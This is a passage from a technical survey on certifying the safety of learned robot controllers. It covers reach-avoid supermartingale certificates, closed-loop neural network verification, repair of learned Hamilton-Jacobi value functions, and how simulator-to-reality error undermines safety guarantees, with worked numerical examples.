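When disturbances are random and occasionally large, a worst-case proof may certify almost nothing. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, prove instead that a policy reaches the target safely with probability at least p, with no time limit. Their certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function R that gives each state a risk score, so low values are good. It has to meet four conditions:

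- R is never negative.
- R is at most 1 at every initial state.
- R is at least 1/(1−p) at every failure state.
- At every state outside the target where R is below 1/(1−p), one step lowers the expected value of R by at least some fixed ε > 0.

A run can fail only if its score R rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1−p). Suppose we stop each run when it reaches the target or that threshold. The average score over all runs never rises, so it stays at or below 1. Because R cannot fall below zero, if a fraction q of the runs reached the threshold, the average would be at least q/(1−p), so q is at most 1−p. The fixed decrease also limits the average number of steps before stopping to at most 1/ε, so runs do not continue forever. The remaining runs, a fraction of at least p, therefore reach the target.

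The function S(x) = 1 − (1−p)R(x) reverses the signs so that positive values correspond to success. It is at least p at the initial states and at most 0 at the failure states. By the same argument, S(x) is a lower bound on the probability of success from x.

For a small example, take a robot on a row of four cells numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 is the target, cell 3 is a failure, and the robot starts in cell 1. Each step takes it one cell toward the target with probability 0.8 and one cell away with probability 0.2. To prove p = 0.95, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. Give the four cells the scores 0, 1, 4.9 and 20:

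- From cell 1, the expected next score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, which is below 1.
- From cell 2, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, which is below 4.9.

All the conditions hold with ε = 0.02, so the robot succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. The exact probability of success is 20/21, or about 95.2 percent. Proving 99 percent would require a score of 100 in cell 3, and no choice of scores could then meet the conditions. As p approaches 1, the threshold grows without bound, so the method cannot prove certain success when there are failure states.

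### From grid points to every state

For a continuous system, Žikelić and colleagues train R and the policy as two neural networks and check the conditions on a grid. Every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At the grid points, the verifier requires the expected score to fall by more than τK, where

K = L_R ( L_f (L_π + 1) + 1 )

and L_R, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes R by at most L_R τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ and its score by at most L_R times that. The two changes add up to τK. If the score falls by more than τK at the grid point, it therefore still falls at every state nearby.

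For the initial and failure states, the verifier passes a whole grid cell through the network at once. It tracks the lowest and highest values that each unit can take, which gives a range that must contain the score of every state in the cell. If the check fails, the points that failed go back into the training data, the grid becomes finer, and training resumes. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes later verifiers that split only the cells that the bounds leave undecided.

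With a limit of three hours per task, Žikelić and colleagues proved probabilities of up to 93.3 percent for a system with two state variables, 92.1 percent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task. In a second experiment, they started from poorly trained policies. When they kept each policy fixed and trained only the certificate, the verifier failed on all three tasks. Training both together produced proofs of 96.7 percent for the two-variable system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance, but none for the pendulum. The method thus works best for building controllers that are easy to verify.

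The grid limits the method to small systems. If L_R is 5, L_f is 1 and L_π is 4, then K is 30, and an expected decrease of 0.03 requires τ = 0.001. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the differences in all coordinates, so a region two units wide needs about 4 million points with two state variables and about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ with four. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate that stays the same over time may also need a large network, which is harder to verify. Letting the certificate change with time gives tighter bounds on the probability.

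Reinforcement learning may supply such certificates as a by-product. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that satisfy a task with probability 1. If the reward is 1 in the states the task requires and 0 elsewhere, the ordinary discounted value is at most 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and subtracting the value from this maximum gives a valid supermartingale. This holds for continuous systems if the expected time to reach the rewarded states is at most H, and the guaranteed decrease is then (1−γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the decrease is 0.0037 for a function that can be as large as 100, so a learned approximation would have to be very accurate to pass the check. Abate and colleagues tested the idea only on finite grid worlds, where they could compute the value function by solving equations.

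### Checking the network and the dynamics together

Closed-loop verification takes a trained controller and a set of starting states, and computes for each step a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. The system passes if none of these sets contains a failure state and at least one lies entirely inside the target. The network's output depends on the current state, unlike the recorded controls of Li and colleagues, so the verifier has to bound that output over whole regions of states.

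Bounding the network and the dynamics separately is simple but can give loose bounds. For example, a network might steer right whenever the car is left of center. A verifier that keeps only the range of positions and the range of steering angles must also cover a car on the left that steers further left, which this network never does. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids this by representing the network and the dynamics in one graph. Its program, CLIPPER, bounds each nonlinear part between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the graph. When the result is too loose to decide whether the property holds, CLIPPER splits a range of states, or the input range of a single network unit, and tries each half separately.

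They compared it with five other tools on twelve tasks from a 2025 competition. In four of the tasks, the property to be proved turned out to be false. Of the other eight, CLIPPER proved six:

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
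| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

The largest systems with a completed proof have six state variables. CLIPPER also computed the reachable sets of a twelve-variable airplane in 14.6 seconds, but the property to prove was one of the four that are false. The number of variables only partly determines the difficulty, since a six-variable task took half a second while no tool solved the four-variable docking task. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER is slow on the unicycle and navigation tasks because it reports each set as a box. When the set rotates, the box around it has to grow, and the excess carries over to the next step.

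Li and colleagues model each drone in the twelve-variable race as a point mass with linear dynamics, and they fix the controls before checking them, so the race is not a fair comparison with the unsolved quadrotor.

### Repairing a learned value function

A value function learned by a neural network can also be verified directly. For pure safety, the verifier must show that the region where the value is positive contains no failures and that the controller keeps the system inside it. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) translates this condition into a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables recording which network units are active. A solver then searches for a violation. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) feeds such violations back into training and argues that spreading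 the search across the whole state space finds more useful ones.

*ConDR* gives a correction for tasks with a time horizon T. If the network violates its differential equation in the optimistic direction by at most δ at every state and time, then every state with a learned value above δT is safe over that horizon. Raising the threshold from 0 to δT therefore removes all false successes. But finitely many samples can give only a probabilistic estimate of the bound δ.

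Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, use the learned function as the starting point for the grid computation of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Their first algorithm, RefineCBF, starts from the smaller of the learned value h and the safety margin g at each grid point, and then repeats

h(x) ← min{ g(x), h(x) + Δ · max over u, min over d of ∇h · f }

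where Δ is a time step, ∇h is the slope of h and f is the rate at which the state changes. If the updates converge, the positive region is a controlled invariant set without failures, however wrong the network was. This is because h starts no higher than g, the usual starting point, and the update preserves that order, so the result never exceeds the true safety value.

The second algorithm, HJ-Patch, only lowers values. It updates only the points near the set's edge whose values are still falling, and their neighbors. If it converges, it finds the largest controlled invariant set inside the region that the network labelled safe.

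In the one-variable example, if a network labels everything between −0.6 and 0.6 as safe, HJ-Patch would cut this back to the true safe set, from −0.5 to 0.5. But the worst disturbance needs 232 steps to push a state from 0.51 past 0.6, so the computation has to extend that far ahead to find the error. If the network instead labels only the states between −0.45 and 0.45 as safe, HJ-Patch leaves the set unchanged because it is already controlled invariant. RefineCBF would enlarge it to include states such as 0.49, from which a controller can enter the smaller set in 162 steps.

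Tonkens and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated wheeled robot, which had four state variables and discovered obstacles as it drove. The value function updated one to three times per second. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, and the tenth may have failed because of a communication delay. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough. Starting the grid computation from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. Enforcing a separate barrier function for each obstacle also led to collisions, since there may be no single control that satisfies them all.

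The theorems cover staying safe, not reaching a target, and they assume that the surroundings do not change during the computation. A new obstacle can put the robot in a state from which no update can save it. Both algorithms need a grid, so a good first guess reduces the number of iterations but not the memory required.

### Scale and conservatism

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) object that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deep networks. This objection has a different answer for state spaces than for networks.

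Large networks are less of a problem because the nominal controller needs no proof. Designers only have to keep the fallback small and train it to be verifiable. Harapanahalli and Coogan do this by training a controller together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which any two runs of the system move closer together, so errors shrink instead of growing as they do in the Lipschitz bound. Faster hardware also helps. On the tasks that two older solvers supported, CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster.

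Speed is now much less of an objection to solving on a grid for systems with up to three or four state variables. Weekly and Bayen solve a three-variable pursuit game on a grid 112 times per second on a workstation, and 66 times per second with a coarser grid on an embedded board, which is fast enough to make a learned value function unnecessary.

The objection about state spaces still stands. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a graphics processor to cut verification time substantially, but reports that the computation needed for its search grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The local checks of Li and colleagues are the best answer so far, because a robot only needs a proof for the states around it, not for the whole space. However, a failed check does not show that a state is unsafe, so some interventions will be unnecessary.

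### What a successful proof assumes

Like the supervisor's guarantee, these proofs require a model that is exact or accurate to within the bounds they use, and a starting state inside the certified set. Worst-case proofs also require every disturbance to stay within its bound. Other assumptions are easier to overlook:

- **Time steps.** For the competition tasks, Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with steps of constant velocity, so their proofs apply to that simplified motion.
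- **Lipschitz constants.** Each constant must be a true upper bound throughout the region. Comparing pairs of sampled states cannot establish one, because a steeper change may lie between the samples. Žikelić and colleagues take the constant for the dynamics as given.
- **Random disturbances.** A supermartingale proof requires the correct probability distribution, with a fresh draw at each step.
- **Controls.** The machine must apply the controls or run the policy that the proof covers.
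- **Target and failure sets.** They must describe what the engineers actually want and fear. A proof about a wall does not cover a glass door missing from the map.

A small error in one of the model's probabilities can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the robot on the row of cells moves toward its target with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. Its chance of success is then 88.6 percent, below the 95 percent the proof guaranteed for the original model.

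## How simulation error breaks the guarantee

The proofs and rollouts described so far concern a simulator or a model. For their supervisor, Hsu and colleagues require that the engineer be able to simulate the dynamics "accurately (or with a nontrivial error bound)".

### The step that fails

The simulation error is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts, f̂(x, u), and the next state the real system reaches, f(x, u).

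The proof of recursive feasibility fails at the step where the supervisor accepts an action u. The supervisor has simulated a successful fallback run from f̂(x_t, u), but the machine arrives at f(x_t, u). Only the second premise, that the simulator is exact, guarantees that these states are the same. With any error, the machine lands in a nearby state that the supervisor has not checked, so the induction fails.

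Simulation error still matters when the supervisor rejects the action. The fallback's run succeeded in the simulator, but the real machine follows a slightly different path, so it can fail even if the fallback controls it from the start.

### How the error grows

Suppose the simulation error is at most e per step while the fallback is in control. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the simulator and fallback together. Start the real and simulated systems in the same state and call the distance between them after t steps Δ_t. The error builds up as the disturbances did in Li and colleagues' certificate: each step contributes at most e, and each later step multiplies that contribution by at most L. After T steps, therefore,

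Δ_T ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation*, prove the same bound for a fixed control sequence. If L = 1, the sum is Te. If L is below 1, it never exceeds e/(1 − L). The table gives the bound as a multiple of e:

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
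| 0.95 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

L has little effect over ten steps, but over a hundred it matters more than e. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bounds have to hold in every state the real or predicted run reaches. An e measured in gentle driving is therefore not valid for an emergency maneuver.

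### Paying for the error with margin

An engineer who knows e can make the supervisor require extra margin. The nominal action counts as the first step, so after k further steps of the fallback the machine may be as far as Δ_{k+1} from the simulated state. The supervisor accepts the action only if the safety margin at every simulated step exceeds the most it could change over that distance, and the target margin passes the same test on arrival. *Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression* (2025) shrinks its constraints by the same sum.

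The extra margin repairs the induction if the claim being proved is that, at every step, running the fallback from x_t would bring the real machine safely to the target. If the supervisor accepts an action, the margin ensures that the claim holds at the next state. If it rejects the action, the machine takes the first step of a fallback run that would succeed on the real machine, so the claim still holds. The fallback must also be able to keep the real machine in the target, not just the simulated one.

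In the one-variable example without the disturbance, the simulator is x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01u, and the real device differs from it by up to e per step. The target margin is never more than 0.2, so a run passes the check only if it reaches the target while Δ_T is still below 0.2.

| Error per step e | Longest run that can pass | Farthest start that passes | Edge of the real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 110 steps | 0.67 | 0.9 |
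| 0.002 | 69 steps | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 33 steps | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.008 | 22 steps | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At e = 0.008, no state outside the target passes. These rejections are warranted, because the drift at 0.2 is 0.002 per step, which together with the error cancels the full control of 0.01. With smaller errors, however, the supervisor rejects some good states. A better simulator has limited benefit, since with L = 1.01 each halving of e adds fewer than 70 steps to the longest run that can pass.

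Much of this loss comes from predicting a long run without measuring the real state again. The alternative is to count the simulation error as part of the disturbance and compute the reach-avoid set for the larger disturbance. The supervisor then only has to check that the next state is in the set despite one step's error, because it measures the state again before the next decision. *Once upon a time step* (2023) makes a similar point about predictive controllers, for which recursive feasibility is a one-step property. In the example, this method recovers the whole real set in the last column. But it requires a correct worst-case set, which engineers cannot compute for large systems.

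Margins can use up most of the allowed region in practice too. In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) control the heating of a simulated apartment building whose rooms must stay between 19 and 24 °C. They set the margins from recorded prediction errors, aiming to cover 99 percent of them. For one learned controller, the margin was 1.17 °C for a prediction 15 minutes ahead and 2.35 °C for one an hour ahead. Taking 2.35 °C off both ends leaves a band 0.3 °C wide. With the margins, violations over a simulated winter week fell from 277 degree-hours to zero, while the electricity bill rose by about 25 percent. Xu and colleagues warn that margins based on a Lipschitz constant can eliminate the allowed region.

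### A certified set with false successes

Suppose nobody knows the model is wrong, so nobody adds a margin. With the disturbance back in the example and |d| ≤ 0.5, the reach-avoid set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. This set is exact, and every simulated run that starts inside it succeeds.

Suppose the true bound on d is 0.6, which is equivalent to a simulation error of 0.001 per step. Full control against the worst disturbance then balances the drift at 0.4, so the real set runs from −0.4 to 0.4.

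| True bound on d | Real set | Simulated false successes, share of certified states | Real false successes in the worst case, share of certified states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0% | 60% |

At 0.8, only the target is left. These are worst-case figures, and a device whose disturbance fluctuates harmlessly around zero would succeed from most of the certified states.

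The supervisor detects the problem too late. In a run that starts at 0.45, a true disturbance of 0.6 pushes outward while the control pushes inward at full strength. The simulation predicts arrival in 181 steps, but the state drifts outward. After 60 steps it is at 0.491, the predicted arrival is 351 steps away, and every check has passed. At step 70 the state crosses 0.5 and the check fails, but the fallback can push no harder than the control already does. The state leaves the allowed region at step 349.

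### Random and systematic error

A simulation error can vary from step to step, as with unmodelled gusts, or push in the same direction every time, as with a wrong mass or a motor weaker than its data sheet. Random errors partly cancel. With L = 1.01, independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation e produce a deviation with a standard deviation of about 18e after 100 steps, while a constant error of size e produces a deviation of 170e.

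More simulated runs do not correct errors in the simulator's dynamics or disturbances. If the simulator uses the wrong friction coefficient, every run uses it. If it includes random gusts, more runs give a more precise estimate of the simulated gusts' effects, but real gusts may have different effects. In the one-variable example, every run of Lin and Bansal's test would succeed, and more runs would only lower the certified violation rate. If the true bound on d is 0.6, up to 20 percent of the certified states fail regardless of the number of runs.

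Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of a systematic error on a larger system, a car with eight state variables. They trained a value function that takes the tires' friction coefficient as an input, so they could deliberately run the supervisor with the wrong coefficient. They tested 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 simulated runs each.

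The car stayed on the track in every run when the assumed coefficient matched the true one or differed from it by up to about 0.10. With a true coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 43 percent of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too high, and in roughly 90 percent when it was 0.30 too high.

Assuming too little grip failed almost as often, in 40 percent of runs at an error of 0.20, although engineers often treat a pessimistic assumption as the safe choice. Sahin and colleagues explain that the supervisor intervenes as though grip were scarce, and its cautious commands can themselves take a car with more grip off the track. The supervisor's protection depends on the set of possible systems including the real one. Raising a disturbance bound keeps the smaller range within the larger one, but a low-friction model does not include a car with high friction. On slippery ground, though,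 assuming too much grip was clearly worse. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for assuming 0.52.

They then tested the supervisor on a full-size car, on a surface whose coefficient they had identified as 0.92. They ran the test with assumed values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, and the car stayed within the track boundaries every time, even though a professional driver was trying to cross them. All four values lie inside the range that had worked in simulation, so the hardware test does not show where the real limit is.

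### Why the bound must come from outside

The error e measures how far f̂ is from f. Simulated runs use only f̂, so e can't be computed from them. Comparing f̂ with a second simulator doesn't give e either, because that gives only the distance between two models.

In practice, the designer chooses the bound. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes robust safety filters as assuming a simulator and a designer-specified range of disturbances, which may include model errors. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), for example, a four-legged robot must jump a 25-centimeter gap, and its filter must allow for pushes of up to 30 newtons on the torso, partly to reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality. Whether 30 newtons covers that simulator's errors depends on how the physical robot behaves.

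Simplified models add another source of error. The theorem in *SAFTER* (2026) covers a reduced model of a walking robot's position and commands. It assumes that a separate walking controller follows those commands well enough, and it does not cover errors in the full body.

An engineer can estimate e by running the machine, comparing each real step with the predicted one, and taking the largest difference. But the supervisor needs the bound in the states where the machine has rarely been. *Physical AI* (2026) remarks that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

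### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

In August 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. They consider a fixed sequence of controls that an engineer wants to certify before running it. The engineer has a simulator and a finite number of isolated real transitions, each consisting of a state, a control and the next state, measured with noise that has a known bound. A certifier either declines or returns a tube, meaning a set of possible states for each time step.

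They prove a trilemma. Once the plan passes through a region without data, no deterministic certifier can have all three of these properties:

- The tube contains the true trajectory for every real system consistent with the data.
- The tube has finite width.
- The certifier assumes nothing about the simulation error away from the data.

The proof constructs two systems that fit the data equally well. Begin with any smooth error function r₀ that agrees with the measurements, and simulate the plan with this correction added. Pick a step τ at which the plan's state and control have no measurement nearby, and draw a small ball around that point which also excludes every other point the plan visits. Let φ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at the center of the ball and 0 outside it. The two systems have the errors

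r₀ + aφ and r₀ − aφ

in one coordinate of the state, where a is any positive number.

Both systems agree with r₀ at every measurement, so the certifier receives identical data and returns the same answer for both. Under the plan, the two trajectories coincide up to step τ. At that step, one system moves a distance a farther up and the other moves the same distance farther down, so they end up 2a apart. A tube that contains both must have a half-width of at least a. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite tube is wide enough.

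In the one-variable example without a disturbance, full control moves the state from 0.4 to 0.394. A real device could exactly match the simulator at every measured state but, in a region around 0.4 narrower than one step, send the state past 1, from where no control can bring it back. Ruling out such a device, which nobody expects, requires knowledge from outside the data.

### What smoothness buys

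Real machines rarely have arbitrarily tall, narrow bumps in their dynamics. Huang and colleagues therefore also study errors whose size, slope and curvature have known bounds. In a gap of radius h, the slope bound limits a bump's height to a multiple of h, and the curvature bound limits it to a multiple of h². A measurement near the plan helps by reducing h.

Within those limits the two systems are still indistinguishable, and the later dynamics can magnify the difference between them. The half-width of the tube at the end of the plan is at least

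a‖G‖ − Ca²

where ‖G‖ is the factor by which the remaining steps stretch a small difference in the coordinates that matter for safety, and C allows for the curvature of the dynamics. In the one-variable example, C is 0 and G is 1.01 raised to the number of remaining steps, so a difference that arises 100 steps before the end grows by a factor of 2.7.

Smoothness makes the necessary width finite but not zero. Huang and colleagues computed a lower bound on this width for a simulated car with six state variables and plans of only twelve steps. The bound was positive for all 64 combinations of time step and coordinate to which the theorem applied, with a maximum of 0.039.

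### ForeReach

Their certifier, ForeReach, gives up the third property. The engineer has to supply a Lipschitz bound on the simulation error, which limits how fast the error can change with each state variable and control. ForeReach then works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of measurements. If two measured errors differ by more than the Lipschitz bound and the noise allow, decline.
2. Start from the set of possible initial states. At each step, combine it with the planned control, and decline if the result leaves the region where the bound applies.
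3. Bound the error over that set. Each measurement limits the error nearby, with a tolerance that grows with distance, and ForeReach keeps only the values that all measurements allow.
4. Compute where the simulator would send the set, add the possible errors, and use the result as the next set.
5. After the last step, issue a certificate only if every set in the tube is clear of the obstacles.

If the simulator matched the device exactly at 0.3 and the error can change by at most 0.01 per unit of distance, the error at 0.4 is at most 0.001. With |d| ≤ 0.5, an error of that size was enough to move the edge of the set from 0.5 to 0.4.

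If the supplied bound is correct, the tube contains the true trajectory. Huang and colleagues tested this on a point mass with four state variables and on the six-variable car. Both "real" systems were second simulations with known equations, so they could calculate a valid bound. Some of the plans they tested followed a corridor where they had measurements, and others left it.

For the point mass, a simpler method fitted a single error bound to all 100 measurements and applied it everywhere. It certified every plan that left the corridor, but its tubes contained none of the true trajectories, and half of those plans hit an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of the plans that left the corridor and 99.8 percent of the safe plans that stayed inside it.

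For the car, ForeReach certified 49 percent of the safe plans inside the corridor with 25 measurements and 98.3 percent with 400. For plans outside the corridor, the share of the simpler method's tubes that contained the true trajectory fell from 42.2 to 4.5 percent over the same range, because more measurements inside the corridor narrowed the tubes everywhere.

The position of the measurements also mattered for plans from a learned policy that outputs 20 controls at once. ForeReach certified 69.5 percent of the safe plans with 400 measurements on a fixed grid, and 97.1 percent with 400 placed along the routes the policy tends to take.

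ForeReach also depends on an accurate simulator. When Huang and colleagues degraded the simulator, the share of safe corridor plans that ForeReach certified fell below half at 16.6 percent degradation for the point mass and at only 1.4 percent for the car.

### When the supplied bound is wrong

The guarantee now depends on the Lipschitz bound, which the data cannot confirm. Two error measurements that differ by more than the bound allows for the distance between them would disprove it. Even if no pair does, the error may still change faster than the bound allows somewhere between or beyond the measurements, by the same bump argument as before.

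Huang and colleagues declared a bound on the error's rate of change that was far too small. In the tested region, the error changed up to 31.7 times as fast as the bound allowed. All the measurements were still consistent with the bound, so the consistency test, the first step of ForeReach, did not detect the mistake. Without measurement noise, the tube was too narrow, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. With noise, it happened to decline, because the allowance for noise widened the tube until it touched the obstacle at step 7. The consistency test detected the mistake only after they halved the declared bound again, and then in just 9 of 140 cases.

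Estimating the bound from the same data doesn't solve this. In one test, the simulation error was constant at every measured speed and began to rise only at a higher speed, so three standard ways of estimating its slope from samples all returned zero.

A usable bound therefore needs other evidence, such as equations of motion with guaranteed tolerances on each parameter. Huang and colleagues tested this on the car by computing a bound valid for every parameter value within a given tolerance. The share of safe corridor plans that ForeReach certified fell from 99.3 percent with 5 percent tolerances to 87 percent with 20 percent tolerances. An engineer can also estimate the gap statistically from hardware runs, but the resulting guarantee is weaker and needs its own assumptions.

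### How far feedback changes the conclusion

The trilemma concerns fixed control sequences, but a fallback policy reacts to the current state, and this feedback can stop errors from growing. In the one-variable example without a disturbance and with e = 0.001, if the controller follows a planned trajectory and adds a correction of −6 times the current deviation, the deviation shrinks by 5 percent per step instead of growing by 1 percent. L is then 0.95, and the deviation never exceeds 20e = 0.02. The correction needs at most 0.12 of the available control, which leaves 0.88 for the plan. The engineer can therefore certify starting states up to 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the supervisor that added up errors along the run and 0.9 for the real set. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Köhler and colleagues that uses the same effect to keep margins bounded in nonlinear systems, but note that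 proving the necessary contraction is hard for a learned model.

Feedback does not remove the first part of the trilemma. Up to step τ, the two indistinguishable systems pass through the same states, so a deterministic policy gives them the same controls. They still jump 2a apart before the policy can observe any difference. Feedback can only pull the trajectories back together afterward, if the jump has not already caused a failure and the controls are strong enough.

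*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) shows how much feedback can achieve with very little knowledge of the system. The system is x⁺ = f(x) + u + w, where f is unknown and w is a bounded disturbance. The controller can choose u freely, in any direction and of any size. It learns about f from each step, so its data come from the states the system visits. Liu proves that a single feedback law can keep the state bounded for every f whose slope, roughly speaking, is below a critical value. At or above that value, every feedback law fails on some system, even without disturbances.

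With one state variable, the critical slope is 3/2 + √2, or about 2.9. *Exploring the capability and limits of the feedback mechanism* also presents this limit. The critical slope falls toward 1 as the number of variables grows, and is below 1.141 for 100 variables and below 1.02 for 1,000. Feedback can therefore work with far less knowledge than a fixed plan needs, but it still requires a limit on the slope of f, and in large systems that limit leaves little room for errors to grow.

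Boundedness is also a much weaker guarantee than safety, because Liu's theorem allows the state to travel any finite distance while the controller learns. In the one-variable example, the allowed region ends at 2 and the control cannot exceed 1, so a single large error can put the state beyond recovery. To prevent this, a supervisor needs a bound on the error before the machine enters the region.

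## Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

A supervisor that simulates its fallback needs a bound on the simulation error, and simulated runs cannot provide one. Three approaches each replace that bound with a different assumption. Engineers can measure the error on the real machine, prepare for a range of errors chosen in advance, or leave the error unknown and bound the success rate in the environment where the machine will work.

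### Measuring single steps

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the error on a walking quadruped and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely operated test arena at Georgia Tech. Their simulator for both was a unicycle model, which has only a position and a heading and moves exactly as commanded. They proceeded as follows:

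1. Drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. One model step later, record the distance between the robot's state and the state the model predicts.
3. Repeat this N times and call the largest distance Λ.
4. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the model.
5. Simulate the controller on this widened model in random scenarios, and change the controller if it fails too often.

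The probability that more than a share ε of all errors drawn this way exceed Λ is at most (1−ε)ᴺ after N draws, as in a test without failures. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, so at least 99.5 percent of errors lie below that value with 95 percent confidence. Λ was also above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 samples that Akella and colleagues had collected. On the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough to cover 97 percent of errors with the same confidence.

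For each robot, they then tried at least ten sets of controllers on the widened model, until one had a success rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. Trying many controllers weakens that confidence because each bad one has a small chance of passing. The paper gives both 300 and 500 as the number of scenarios per test. Ten bad controllers would have up to a 40 percent chance of producing at least one pass with 300 scenarios, and about a 6 percent chance with 500.

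Without further tuning, the chosen controllers completed all 40 hardware tests on the Robotarium, where three other robots moved unpredictably, and all 10 on the quadruped. These tests alone show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 7.2 percent on the Robotarium and below 26 percent on the quadruped.

The guarantee for Λ covers one step. A Robotarium run could last 200 steps. If the error had an independent 0.5 percent chance of exceeding Λ at each step, it would do so at least once in 63 percent of such runs. The measurements also seem to have begun just after the robot stopped at a waypoint, whereas a quadruped in operation is usually in mid-stride.

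The verification runs drew a new random disturbance at every step, so they did not test the controllers against a constant error, such as one caused by a weak motor. A worst-case check against Λ would probably have rejected every controller, because at the Robotarium's speed limits the model's state changes by only about 0.1 per step, half of Λ.

### A bound that varies with state and input

A single number for the gap has to cover the worst spot in the arena, so it is too large where the simulator is accurate. In March 2026, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap replaced the single number with a function γ(x, u) in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. A controller then needs a wide margin only where the model is poor. However, they measured the gap between two models, a simple equation of motion and a detailed physics simulator with random noise. They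 assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real machines to future work.

They construct γ in four steps:

1. Cover the state space with balls of radius ε and choose a finite list of inputs.
2. At the center of each ball, apply each input n times in the simulator and compare the average next state with the equation's prediction.
3. From a chosen family of functions, fit the lowest one that stays above all these differences by a tolerance δ₁.
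4. Raise the fitted function by Lε + δ₂, where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the equation, the simulator's average and the fitted function.

The term Lε accounts for the states between the centers, and the two tolerances account for the random error in the averages. If the variance of the next state is at most M, then by Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an average of n runs is off by more than δ is at most M/(nδ²).

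Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A controller built with their earlier method, which treats the simulator as deterministic, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, all from the same starting state. For a simulated pendulum, the new controller kept the average of 1,000 runs inside the safe set, but the earlier one did not.

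The stated guarantees, 95.95 percent for the TurtleBot and 93.8 percent for the pendulum, apply only to the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, if half the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit a wall on the right, the average trajectory goes down the middle and hits neither.

The inputs to the theorem are also uncertain. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants from samples, and the variance bound in a similar way. Huang and colleagues showed that estimating Lipschitz constants from samples can fail badly. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of an inaccurate average at one state and input, but the fitted function has to lie above the true differences at every state and input at once.

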